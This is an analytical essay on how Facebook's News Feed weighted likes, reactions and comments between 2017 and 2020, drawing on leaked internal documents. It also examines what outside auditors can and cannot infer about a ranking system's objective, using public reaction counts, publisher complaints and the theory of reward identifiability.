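# What the Facebook outrage case teaches about auditing a deployed system's objective from outside

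## How Facebook's feed scored posts from 2017 to 2020

An outside audit, or black-box audit, infers how a system works from its inputs and outputs, without access to its code, weights or internal documents. People attempt such audits when a company runs a system that affects many users but doesn't disclose how it works. Usually nobody can check the auditor's answer, because the company never releases that information.

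Between 2017 and 2020, Facebook's News Feed, the list of posts that users see when they open the site or app, gave extra weight to comments, reshares and emoji reactions. Publishers, political parties and researchers complained that the feed was rewarding outrage, but they couldn't see the formula. In 2021 a former employee leaked thousands of internal documents, which made it possible to compare what outsiders had inferred with what Facebook's staff had written. That comparison requires a fairly exact account of how the feed scored posts, and the public record is less clear on some points than most retellings suggest.

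### The scoring formula

Facebook's feed once showed posts in chronological order, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. That works until there is too much to read. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), three Facebook managers, wrote in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* that more than a thousand posts could appear in one person's feed. The feed therefore needs a way to choose which posts go at the top.

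In 2010 Facebook ranked posts with a formula called EdgeRank, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). The formula multiplied a score for how much the user wanted to hear from the poster by a weight for the type of item (photos above text, for instance), and lowered the result as the post aged. Engineers set all of this by hand. Facebook later used machine learning for most of this work, and the newer system starts by predicting what each user will do.

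For every pairing of a user with a post, the system estimates how likely the user is to like the post, react to it with an emoji, comment on it or reshare it. These recorded actions are what the industry calls engagement. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight, which is the number of points that type of engagement is worth relative to a like. It adds up the results, adjusts the total for how close the user is to the poster, and sorts the posts from the highest total to the lowest. Narayanan pieced the 2018 version together from Facebook's public descriptions and the leaked documents, and in simplified form it looks like this:

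score = closeness × [ w(like) × P(like) + w(reaction) × P(reaction) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(reshare) × P(reshare) + … ]

Each P is a probability between 0 and 1, estimated by a model that learned from past behaviour, and each w is a weight chosen by Facebook employees. The short list of these weights was a large part of the feed's ranking objective, meaning the quantity its designers built the algorithm to increase.

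An invented example shows how much those numbers matter. Suppose a certain user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 2% chance of leaving an emoji reaction and a 1% chance of commenting. For an article about a political quarrel, shared by another friend, the chances are 5%, 6% and 3%. If all three actions count equally, the photo scores 0.23 and the article 0.14, so the photo goes first. Under the values Facebook adopted for 2018, a reaction counts for 5 likes and a comment for 30, so the photo scores 0.60 and the article 1.25, and the article goes first. The order changes even though the user's tastes are the same, and even if nobody at the company prefers quarrels. If a stranger had posted the article and the formula multiplied its total by 0.3, its score would drop to about 0.38 and the photo would go first again.

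The real system had more stages than this. According to Lada and colleagues, it first gathered the eligible posts, including old ones the user had missed and ones the user had already seen that had since started "an interesting conversation" among friends. It ran integrity checks to decide whether a post should face restrictions. A lightweight model then cut the list to about 500, the main models scored and sorted those, and a last pass varied the types of content so that, for example, several videos did not appear in a row. They wrote this in January 2021, just after the period at issue, but the outline fits an earlier public account by Facebook's head of News Feed. *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018) listed four elements: the inventory of stories, the signals, the predictions and a relevancy score. The extra stages matter to an auditor because comments could affect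 the feed apart from their weight in the score, by making a post the user had already seen eligible again.

### The January 2018 change and its two aims

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced a new goal for its feed, a measure called meaningful social interactions (MSI). MSI was a points total for engagement that took account of who was interacting with whom. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company would favour what friends and family shared and cut back posts from publishers and brands, according to the Reuters report carried as Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). He wrote that watching video or reading news on Facebook was too often "just a passive experience" (quoted in Nieman Lab, 2018). Mosseri wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018) that the feed would be more about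 connecting with people and "less about consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg also presented the change as good for users' happiness and health.

Zuckerberg warned that he expected the change to reduce time on Facebook and some measures of engagement, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook overhauls news feed to prioritise family and friends*.

The leaked documents contain a second motive, which was to reverse a fall in engagement. Rachel Metz of CNN Business went through them for *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021) and found charts from late 2017 that showed commenting, liking and resharing all falling. She writes that Facebook decided to make a change quickly. Staff settled on the new goal in November and had a first version ready by the end of December. According to a November 2019 research note that Metz read, the change worked, with social interactions, daily users,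 revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds all rising during 2018.

This undercuts the public story less than it might seem, because a company can want both its users to talk to their friends and engagement to recover, and a measure that counts comments serves both aims. Facebook's spokeswoman told Metz that "a significant amount of internal and external research" lay behind MSI, and that it was no "sea change", since ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. But in its January announcements, Facebook said it was giving up some engagement for the sake of well-being, without disclosing that engagement was already falling and that it wanted to reverse the fall.

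A careful outsider could still have worked out part of the new objective. The day after the announcement, Axios (2018) reported that Facebook was moving away from time spent as a measure of success and towards "engagement" such as comments. That was a fair description of the objective, and it did not rely on a leak.

### How many points each action earned

Metz reports the scale of weights given in an internal note from December 2017, where staff labelled it the final weight for the metric in the first half of 2018.

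| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

| Relationship between the people interacting | Multiplier applied to the total |
|---|---|
| Members of the same group | 0.5 |
| Strangers | 0.3 |

A comment counted as "significant" if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words), so even a short insult could qualify. A share or message could qualify with a photo or video instead.

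Facebook used a survey and experiments to arrive at these values. Staff asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. People cared more about whom they were dealing with than about the type of interaction, which supports the multipliers. Many put a low value on having their own posts reshared. Staff also analysed experiments in which some posts received a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts the recipients would write. So comments scored highly partly because receiving them kept people posting. That effect doesn't show whether people scrolling past were glad to see the exchange. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the non-profit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note didn't mention surveying users about the content itself.

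In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan interprets the multipliers as a deliberate attempt to favour posts from friends and family, even where this reduced engagement in the short run. If Facebook had only wanted to maximise engagement, it would not have needed a separate adjustment, because the learned predictions could already have reflected how much each user liked posts from friends. On this reading, the formula included the announced aim, alongside weights that could work against it.

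It is also unclear whether the points in the table were the weights Facebook used to rank posts. The Wall Street Journal, which published the points in September 2021, described them as a system for measuring success. Engineers use a success measure after users have reacted, adding up the points generated under two versions of the feed and keeping the version with more. Ranking weights are used to score and order posts before anyone has reacted. The two sets of numbers may well be the same, and it would be natural to make them similar, but engineers can also tune the ranking weights to whatever values raise the success measure.

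Narayanan uses the points as weights in the ranking formula, which he calls his "best understanding". The evidence for this is fairly strong for emoji reactions, because the Washington Post, as summarised by Nieman Lab (2021), reported that the ranking algorithm itself treated a reaction as worth five likes. The published evidence is thinner for the 30 points on comments and reshares. The formula also cannot account for the whole live score. According to the same summary, a few posts had scores as high as a billion. A handful of probabilities multiplied by weights of 30 or less could not produce a score that high, so the live system must have contained other terms or multipliers that the table leaves out. The table is therefore good evidence of which interactions Facebook wanted more of, but weaker evidence of how far a comment moved a given post up a given person's feed.

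The feed also differed between countries. According to Metz, staff found in April 2018 that reliance on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of that September, Facebook had chosen 11 countries for what staff called a "more balanced strategy" that included more video. An auditor in one of those countries would have been studying a somewhat different system from the one in the United States.

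### What happened to the angry reaction

Facebook added emoji reactions, including "love", "haha" and "angry", beside the like button in 2016. The angry reaction has since become the symbol of the case, and Facebook changed its weight in the feed's scoring several times.

In 2017 Facebook gave an angry reaction the weight of five likes, according to Nieman Lab's summary of the Washington Post's reporting. The company cut the weight to four in 2018, by the dating in The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. It cut the weight again in 2020, to one and a half, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, which also draws on the Post. Facebook set the weight at zero in September 2020, but the internal post that Metz quotes, dated 15 September, describes changes planned for around 1 October. The difference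 of about two weeks could matter to anyone comparing the feed just before and just after the change.

Until that last step, every reaction carried the same weight. A heart on a wedding photo and an angry face on a news story each counted for five likes at first, then four, then one and a half. Facebook was therefore promoting strong responses in general, and retellings in which it singled out anger are wrong about the design.

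Some staff wanted to score the reactions separately sooner. According to a December 2019 note, users in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. The note also mentioned proposals to stop treating all reactions alike. But that meant deciding which emotions were worth more, and Facebook held back. "The voice of caution won out", one employee wrote, as quoted in The Hill. The company had mixed reasons for eventually acting. A July 2020 planning document lists zero as the final proposal for the angry face, after a discussion with the communications department about whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". By then Facebook's own researchers had linked angry reactions to misinformation and low-quality news.

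Reshares also lost most of their weight in the first half of 2020, falling from 30 points to 1.5, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. (The 30 applied to reshares with something added; a bare reshare had earned 5.) Comments kept a high weight and became by far the most valuable thing a post could attract. Narayanan suspects that this favoured posts designed to start arguments in the comments, but he says nobody can be sure without more documents. The earlier example is consistent with his suspicion, since most of the political article's score came from comments. If every reaction to the article had been an angry face, setting that weight to zero would have lowered its score from 1.25 to 0.95, still well above the holiday photo's 0.60.

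### The leak, and what outsiders had before it

All of this is public because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies. The documents number in the thousands, according to NPR's reporting in WHYY's *The Facebook Papers*. The Wall Street Journal published the first stories in September 2021. A consortium of 17 news organisations, including CNN, then obtained the redacted copies, and the Washington Post published its article on the emoji weights on 26 October.

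Reporters chose what to write about, so for a while the public mostly had extracts. In 2022 Gizmodo began releasing the files themselves, with outside experts reviewing and redacting them. Even that set has important gaps. Cameron and colleagues list a series of internal notes explaining the MSI metric but say they left out parts one and three because those contain sensitive information about the company. Narayanan found few documents from after the first half of 2020, so the later weights are mostly unknown.

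Before September 2021, outsiders had much less information about the score. Facebook had described the kinds of prediction that went into it but had never published the weights. Its public statements could also be misleading. In 2017 the company said that reactions counted only "a little more than likes", but by the end of that year they counted five times as much.

The richest public data were the counts of likes, comments, shares and reactions beneath public posts. By the summer of 2016, the software engineer Max Woolf had collected reaction counts from the Facebook pages of CNN, the BBC, Fox News and others, and picked out the posts where one reaction dominated. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook's news feed and the tyranny of 'positive' content* (2016) reported that Fox News stories tended to provoke anger more than anything else. Anyone with some programming skill could repeat this analysis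 after January 2018 to look for a change, and publishers and political parties could track how their own posts performed.

A count of angry reactions includes only people who saw a post and responded. It leaves out people who scrolled past the post and people who never saw it because the feed ranked it too low. Outsiders generally lacked exposure data, meaning records of what users were shown, and they couldn't see what the same users would have been shown under another rule, such as newest first. Without that information, a page full of angry reactions might mean that the algorithm was promoting anger, that the page's readers were angry, or both.

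Meta, Facebook's successor company, publishes more than Facebook used to. It now says that over 100 prediction models help rank posts from friends, groups and followed pages, and it sorts many of these models into broad groups by usefulness. It lists the models alphabetically within each group and still doesn't publish their weights. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. Like Facebook's, the formula multiplied each predicted probability by a weight and added the results.

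## Stating what an audit claims: direction, mechanism, magnitude and intent

People who said that Facebook's algorithm rewarded outrage could have meant at least four things: that the feed showed users more angry posts than some other feed would have (direction), that a particular part of the system, such as the five points for an angry reaction, caused this (mechanism), that the effect was large (magnitude), or that Facebook wanted it (intent). Each claim needs its own evidence, because proving one usually does not prove the others.

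### What would support or refute each claim

A direction claim needs a comparison. An auditor can support it by showing that the ranked feed showed a group of users a larger share of angry posts than an alternative feed would have, such as one with the newest posts first. If the share was equal or smaller, the claim is false for those users and that alternative. The result also depends on who the users are, so a feed that favours angry posts among one group might not do so among calmer users. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan objects to blaming only negative people or only an algorithm that rewards negativity, because he thinks most such effects come from both together.

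Supporting a mechanism claim requires changing one part of the system and leaving the rest alone, which Facebook's staff could do. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that data scientists came to suspect a part of the score called downstream MSI. It raised a post if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, staff reduced this part for civic and health posts, and false content spread less. This is good evidence that downstream MSI was helping false content spread, but the tests don't show how much it helped angry content. If angry posts had kept their rankings after a similar change, the mechanism claim would have failed for downstream MSI, but the direction claim could still have been true.

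Magnitude claims cause the most confusion because people often don't say what they are measuring. A Facebook spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." In a staff memo of October 2021, Facebook proposed a test: if it were the chief cause of political polarisation, polarisation should be rising wherever Facebook is popular, and in a number of countries it had fallen. This is a reasonable argument against Facebook being the main cause of polarisation everywhere, but it has no bearing on whether the 2018 change raised the share of angry posts in people's feeds by, say, a fifth. An auditor therefore has to name an outcome, an amount and an alternative to compare against, and the claim fails if the measured amount is clearly smaller than the stated one.

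No one can infer the magnitude of an effect from the weights either. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and reduced the chance that each user would see it. A 10% reduction hardly changed how many people the post reached, but a 20% reduction cut its reach tenfold. He attaches no importance to the exact figures, but they show how a small change in a score could have a large effect on what people see, or almost none.

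A claim about intent requires evidence of what the designers wrote, which options they considered and why they rejected some. Facebook's internal note on how its staff chose the weights is evidence of this kind. Documents in which designers asked for more anger would support the claim that they wanted it, while documents showing that they expected less anger and were surprised would count against it.

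### Two posts and several explanations

Suppose post A receives 1,000 likes, 50 love reactions and 10 long comments. Post B, which makes many readers angry, receives 300 likes, 50 angry reactions and 60 long comments. For simplicity, assume the feed applies Facebook's disclosed points directly to these counts instead of to predictions, and doesn't adjust for who is interacting with whom. A scores 1,000 + 250 + 300 = 1,550 points and B scores 300 + 250 + 1,800 = 2,350, so the feed ranks B first.

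The angry reactions contributed nothing to B's original lead, since B's 50 angry faces earned the same 250 points as A's 50 hearts. B lost 700 points to A on likes and gained 1,500 on comments. If Facebook sets the weight of angry reactions to zero, B still has 2,100 points and still wins. An outsider who sees only the counts and the order might well blame the angry reactions by mistake.

Other weights would have produced the same order for different reasons:

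| Possible weights (like, love, angry, comment) | Post A | Post B | Post B with angry set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed points: 1, 5, 5, 30 | 1,550 | 2,350 | 2,100, still ahead |
| Mostly angry reactions: 1, 1, 20, 1 | 1,060 | 1,360 | 360, falls behind |
| Comments only: 0, 0, 0, 1 | 10 | 60 | 60, still ahead |
| All actions equal: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1,060 | 410 | 360, behind throughout |

Seeing B on top rules out only the last row. If a like is worth one point, B wins whenever

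comment weight + angry weight − love weight > 14

and a great many combinations satisfy that. The disclosed points give 30 on the left-hand side, and the weights dominated by the angry reaction give 20.

The example also shows that making people angry is different from getting angry reactions. B may have attracted its 60 comments because it made people furious. In that case the feed rewards posts for provoking anger through the comments they attract, and would keep doing so after Facebook removed the angry reaction from the score. For this pair, an auditor would be right to say that the feed favours posts that make people angry, but wrong to call the angry reaction the mechanism.

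### Why rankings do not determine a unique objective

The two posts are a small case of a general result. Suppose a system scores each item by multiplying its signals x₁, x₂, … by fixed weights w₁, w₂, … and adding up. Leaving ties aside, item i comes before item j exactly when

w₁(xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁) + w₂(xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂) + … > 0

Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, describe geometrically which weights could produce a given ranking. Each comparison of two items divides the space of possible weights in half, and the true weights lie on one side. The weights that fit the whole ranking lie on the correct side of every division. They form a convex region, meaning that if two sets of weights both produce the ranking, any average of them does too. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number also leaves the ranking unchanged. Because each comparison in a ranking without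 ties is a strict inequality, small enough changes to the weights don't alter a finite ranking either. So even if an auditor fixes the weight of a like at one point, such a ranking is consistent with a range of values for the other weights.

That family can be quite small. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2018) examines a ranking of 100 computer science departments that combines two citation measures. Moving the relative weight from one extreme to the other produced 336 different rankings. On average, then, a ranking would fix the weight to within about 0.3% of its range, although the most stable one covered 2%. An auditor can learn a great deal from a long and varied list if they know that the score is a weighted sum and can see every input. Outsiders studying Facebook could do neither with any confidence.

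Researchers in machine learning face a harder version of the problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the rewards an agent is pursuing from how it behaves. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the possible answers in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem as follows. An agent moves between states, and its policy π picks an action in each one. The policy is optimal for a list of rewards R, one per state, if and only if for every action a

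(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The condition holds when the agent cannot expect more reward in any state by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. A list of zeros always satisfies it, because no action then earns more than any other. Perfect knowledge of the policy is therefore never enough to identify one list of rewards.

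Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate how much of an agent's reward function its behaviour leaves undetermined when it chooses partly at random but favours better actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards. The agent's choice probabilities provide only 30 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves 10 numbers free, because for any long-run values assigned to the 10 states, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the observed behaviour.

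Economists have a similar difficulty with revealed preference, the practice of inferring what people want from what they choose. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) note in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that complete indifference is consistent with any set of choices. They also prove that a growing series of well-spread choices leads to a single preference if, whenever x is at least as good as y, some option very close to x is strictly better than some option very close to y. Some technical conditions must also hold. The economist then recovers how a person ranks the options, but not how strongly they prefer one to another.

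Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh set aside differences in units, such as whether rewards are in dollars or cents. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add that nobody needs a unique answer if all the remaining candidates lead to the same result in the intended use. A direction claim can therefore succeed where a mechanism claim fails. The first three rows of the table all rank B above A, so the feed favours B in this case whichever row is right. But the rows lead to different predictions about what will happen if Facebook changes the angry weight, which a regulator proposing that change would want to know.

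### Observations that would separate the candidates

The simplest remedy is to compare posts that differ in one signal. For example, two posts might have equal likes and comments, but one has 50 love reactions and the other has 50 angry ones. They tie under the disclosed points, but the angry post scores 950 points higher under the weights dominated by the angry reaction. A second pair that differs only in likes would distinguish the disclosed points from the row where only comments count.

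Le Merrer and Trédan (2016), in *Uncovering Influence Cookbooks*, turned this idea into a procedure for services such as Klout, which ranked people by their online influence. The auditor creates several identical profiles, performs a different action on each, and repeats the weaker actions until those profiles match the one that received the strongest action once. If it takes ten of one action to match one of another, the second is worth ten times as much. Where an action affects several signals at once, the auditor solves a set of linear equations. Le Merrer and Trédan compare this to weighing fruit on an old scale that shows only which side is heavier. The method yields ratios between weights, and it can't prove that a signal is unused, because its weight might be too small to detect.

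A change in one weight is just as useful, as the last column of the table shows. Whether A overtakes B when the angry weight goes to zero tells us whether the angry reaction was decisive. Real changes seldom alter only one weight. According to Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'*, when Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, it also raised "love" and "sad" to two likes each. An angry post that then fell behind a loving one could have done so partly because the loving one had gained.

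Auditors can also watch the same system in different environments. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always walks to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care a little about square y, which it passes on the way. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls so that x is far away and y is close. They prove that an experimenter who could design any environment could recover the rewards, apart from their units, using a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. For a feed, the equivalent would be to find users whose angry reactions and comments don't go together, such as people who often press the angry button but rarely write anything.

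How often one post beats another can also be informative. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the values, while comparisons with a certain kind of random error also reveal how far apart they are, because errors are more common when the values are close. This works only if the errors have the assumed form, and every method here depends on some such assumption. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that the standard models of how preferences lead to behaviour are very simple and will usually be wrong in practice. An auditor who fits a weighted sum to Facebook's feed ignores the filters and the reshuffling for variety that are applied in addition to the score, and could get precise weights for a formula that Facebook never used.

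### Side effects and intent

Even an auditor who knew every weight would not know what the designers wanted. Narayanan's example is online advertisements with pictures of earwax and toenail fungus. These are more likely to appear because the system counts clicks, and slightly more people click on them out of morbid curiosity than the very few who click on any other advertisement, than because someone enjoys disgusting people. The system does not measure the disgust of everyone else. Posts that provoke anger could rise to the top of a feed in the same way if the objective is comments and angry people write more of them. In a memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's data scientists likewise wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

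An audit should not assume that a system's results are exactly what it was designed to produce, because that would settle the question of intent before anyone had looked for evidence of it. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from this assumption, which is usually expressed as "the purpose of a system is what it does". Scott Alexander replies on his blog Astral Codex Ten that New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide and that this is plainly not their purpose.

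Dash's point has a better version, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* gives the reading most commenters preferred: if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody fixes it, perhaps the stated purpose matters less than some other one. Alexander agrees that this is worth considering as one explanation among several. On this reading, the date of an intent claim matters. In April 2020, according to an internal memo by the team leader Anna Stepanov, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider reduction of the boost for long reshare chains, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." That is evidence that he put engagement ahead of a fix once he knew of the problem, but much weaker evidence that anybody was seeking anger in January 2018.

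### A form to fill in before collecting data

Writing the claim down in advance makes it harder for an auditor to drift from one kind of claim to another after seeing the results. The form needs five entries, filled in here for an imaginary audit of a feed.

| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One kind of claim, and the result that would refute it | Direction: the ranked feed shows a larger share of angry political posts than the baseline. An equal or smaller share refutes this. |
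| Baseline | The alternative that the auditor will compare with the system | The posts the same users would have seen at the same moments with the newest first |
| Population | The users, country and type of post | Adult daily users in the United States who agree to take part; political posts only |
| Period | Start and end dates, and any known changes to the system between them | 1 February to 31 March, with no announced ranking change |
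| Rival explanation | Another cause that would produce the same result, and a way to check it | The feed favours accounts that users interact with often, and these happen to be angrier. Check by comparing angry and calm posts from the same account. |

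## Reading public reaction counts and the complaints of publishers and parties

Before the leak, an outsider who suspected that Facebook's feed favoured angry posts had two easy-to-get kinds of evidence, the reaction counts beneath public posts and what publishers and political parties said about how their own posts were doing. Both contained information about the feed but were easy to misread.

### Angry reactions to Congress before the MSI change

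For *‘Anger’ topped ‘love’ when Facebook users reacted to lawmakers’ posts*, published in July 2018, the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, counted the reactions to 360,173 posts by members of Congress. The report compares two periods of equal length, one before and one after the 2016 US presidential election. The first began on 24 February 2016, when Facebook introduced the emoji reactions, and the second ended on 24 July 2017.

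| Reaction | Before the election | After the election | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 3.6 million | nearly 14 million | 3.9 |
| Sad | 1.5 million | 4.8 million | 3.2 |
| Love | 7 million | about 12 million | 1.7 |
| Like | 111 million | 129 million | 1.2 |

Pew reported a 385% increase in angry reactions, and The New Republic repeated the figure. But the later count was 385% of the earlier one, so the increase was about 285%.

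These numbers came out six months after Facebook announced MSI, but the second period ended more than five months before the announcement, so they are not evidence about its effects. Pew Research Center's *Taking Sides on Facebook*, a larger study of 737,598 posts by 599 members, continues to the end of 2017. Angry reactions made up 2% of all reactions before the election, and by December 2017 had reached 9% on Democrats' posts and 13% on Republicans'. Anyone who compared 2018 with 2016 would have attributed to MSI a rise that was well under way before the announcement.

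The election explains part of that rise. Democrats in Congress expressed opposition in 6% of their posts during Obama's last two years, in 33% at the peak in March 2017 and in 24% towards the end of that year. On average, 13% of the reactions to a confrontational post were angry, compared with 3% for other posts. If readers had responded at those rates throughout, the increase from 6% to 24% would have raised the angry share on Democrats' posts from 3.6% to 5.4%. This estimate is rough because the rates are averages over both parties and nearly two years, but it suggests that a change in what Democrats wrote explains some of the rise and that much of it has other causes.

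An earlier Pew study found that angry reactions rose from 5% to 18% of all reactions to the news links that Democrats shared, according to Courthouse News. On Republicans' posts they stayed at around 10%, as Axios (2018) reported six days before the MSI announcement. This difference also points to the election, because a feed that had simply begun to favour anger would probably have raised both figures.

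The buttons were also new in the first period, and people needed time to get used to them. The love reaction was just as new, so its growth gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. If love reactions grew 1.7 times purely through familiarity, then angry reactions grew about 2.3 times as much as familiarity would explain.

Facebook's ranking also changed during these months. It began giving reactions extra weight in February 2017, according to The Next Web's *Facebook now ranks your ❤️️’s above your ?’s* (2017). HuffPost's *Facebook Prioritizes What Makes You 'Sad' Or 'Angry' Over What You 'Like'* reported that the weight was the same for every reaction. Equal weights can't directly explain why anger outgrew love, but the extra weight could have given more exposure to any post that provoked strong feelings, and many political posts in 2017 provoked anger. So Pew's counts rule out MSI as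 the cause of the rise up to that point, but not ranking altogether.

### NewsWhip's report on early 2019

*The state of Facebook publishing in 2019* (Nicholson, 2019), a March 2019 report from NewsWhip, which tracks social media engagement, seemed to cover the right period. It found that engagement with web content was at least 50% higher each week than in the same week of 2018, with roughly the same number of posts. Politics accounted for 36 of the top 100 stories. "Angry" was the top reaction to political content, and Fox News led all English-language publishers in engagement, according to Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019). The headline attributed the anger to the algorithm change, but the article said the same content might have risen without it.

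The 50% figure is poor evidence about the change. Engagement was only about 10% higher than in early 2017, so engagement in early 2018 must have been about 27% below early 2017, and much of the later increase was a recovery. More importantly, most of the early weeks of 2018 also came after the MSI announcement, so the comparison is largely between two periods under MSI.

Fox News's lead was not new. The publisher had already drawn a lot of anger in the reaction counts that Max Woolf collected in 2016. According to Vice, its main page had received 80% more reactions, comments and shares than CNN's over three years, even though it had 17 million followers and CNN had 31 million. The top publisher could also change quickly. Nicholson (2019) reported in *The top publishers on Facebook in March 2019* that the Daily Mail overtook Fox News that same month.

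Angry reactions were also rare among the most popular posts, making up less than 1% of the reactions to the top 10,000, according to NewsWhip's report as quoted by Republic World (2019). Even if each counted as much as five likes, they would have supplied less than 5% of the points those posts earned from likes and reactions, before counting any comments. The angry button therefore seems unlikely to have been what put most of these posts at the top.

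An angry face also doesn't always mean that a post has set people against each other. Outside politics, NewsWhip found that stories about animals rescued from owners who had mistreated them drew many angry reactions, presumably directed at the owners.

A better clue had appeared a year earlier but attracted less notice. In January 2016 comments made up 3.36% of the engagement on a top Facebook post, and after the MSI change they made up 11%, according to NewsWhip figures in Nieman Lab (2018). Comments had also risen for a while around Trump's inauguration, so politics may have contributed again. But if a feed starts to reward comments, its top posts should have more of them, as NewsWhip found. NewsWhip added that controversial or political links were more likely to attract comments. By March 2018, an outsider could therefore have used public data to form a reasonable hypothesis that the mechanism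 involved comments.

Researchers still use reaction counts, but with better controls. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, compared nearly 7.9 billion reactions to the posts of 40 news organisations with reactions to 21 non-news pages. If people had merely become less active on Facebook, reactions should have fallen for both groups. Pew and NewsWhip had no such comparison group for angry reactions.

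### What publishers and parties learned from their own posts

People who run a large Facebook page can see how many users each of their posts reached, which public counts don't show. They post every day, look at the results and do more of whatever worked, which amounts to a long series of small experiments on much the same audience. The experiments are poorly controlled, because nobody assigns the tone of a post at random and the news changes from day to day. But a social media team that has published thousands of posts should notice when attacks start to reach more users than policy announcements.

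Hagey and Horwitz describe an email that Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, sent to a senior Facebook official in the autumn of 2018. Peretti's example was a BuzzFeed list of 21 remarks that nearly every white person had supposedly made. The list drew 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, and many commenters criticised BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. News videos and articles about self-care and animals had trouble reaching an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

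Under the disclosed point values, 16,000 comments would earn 480,000 points if every comment was long enough to count as significant, or 144,000 if all the exchanges were also between strangers. A pleasant article would need that many likes to match the comments alone.

BuzzFeed had a stake because it depended on Facebook for readers, and its traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. But Peretti was complaining about a post that had done well for BuzzFeed. A publisher that only wanted more traffic would have had little reason to bring it up, which makes his account of the direction more believable.

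Political parties told Facebook something similar. Two of the company's researchers wrote an internal report on their conversations with European parties in April 2019. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* identifies it as "Political Party Response to '18 Algorithm Change". An unnamed Polish party's social media team estimated that the party's posts had shifted from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the researchers wrote that the party had made this shift "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to make them, but "you use what works".

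The Polish statement is more useful because it compares the periods before and after the change. The Spanish statement describes only what worked in 2019, and attacks may have worked just as well in 2017.

Dominik Batorski, a founder of the Polish analytics firm Sotrender, later compared the Polish story with the parties' public posts. His results, in a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) carried, support only part of it. A mix of positive and negative posts had done well before 2018, but afterwards negative posts were more likely to get many shares. However, Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Neither party's posts fit the claim that the algorithm made a party more negative, though the unnamed party may have been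 another one. Batorski also looked only at official pages, and Law and Justice's attacks on LGBT "ideology", for example, did not appear on its main account.

The incentive to attack could have grown even if some parties did not respond to it. A party that does respond has a motive to blame Facebook's algorithm, because that is more comfortable than admitting it chose to run a nasty campaign.

### How Republicans read their losses

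Publishers and parties usually see only their own reach, which can mislead them about the effect of a ranking change. Suppose that in 2017 positive and negative posts each reach 20,000 people on average, and that after a ranking change positive posts reach 10,000 and negative posts 18,000. A party that publishes both kinds will notice that its negative posts now reach 1.8 times as many people as its positive ones. A party that publishes only negative posts will see its reach fall by 10% and may conclude that Facebook is suppressing its posts, even though the change favoured negative posts over positive ones.

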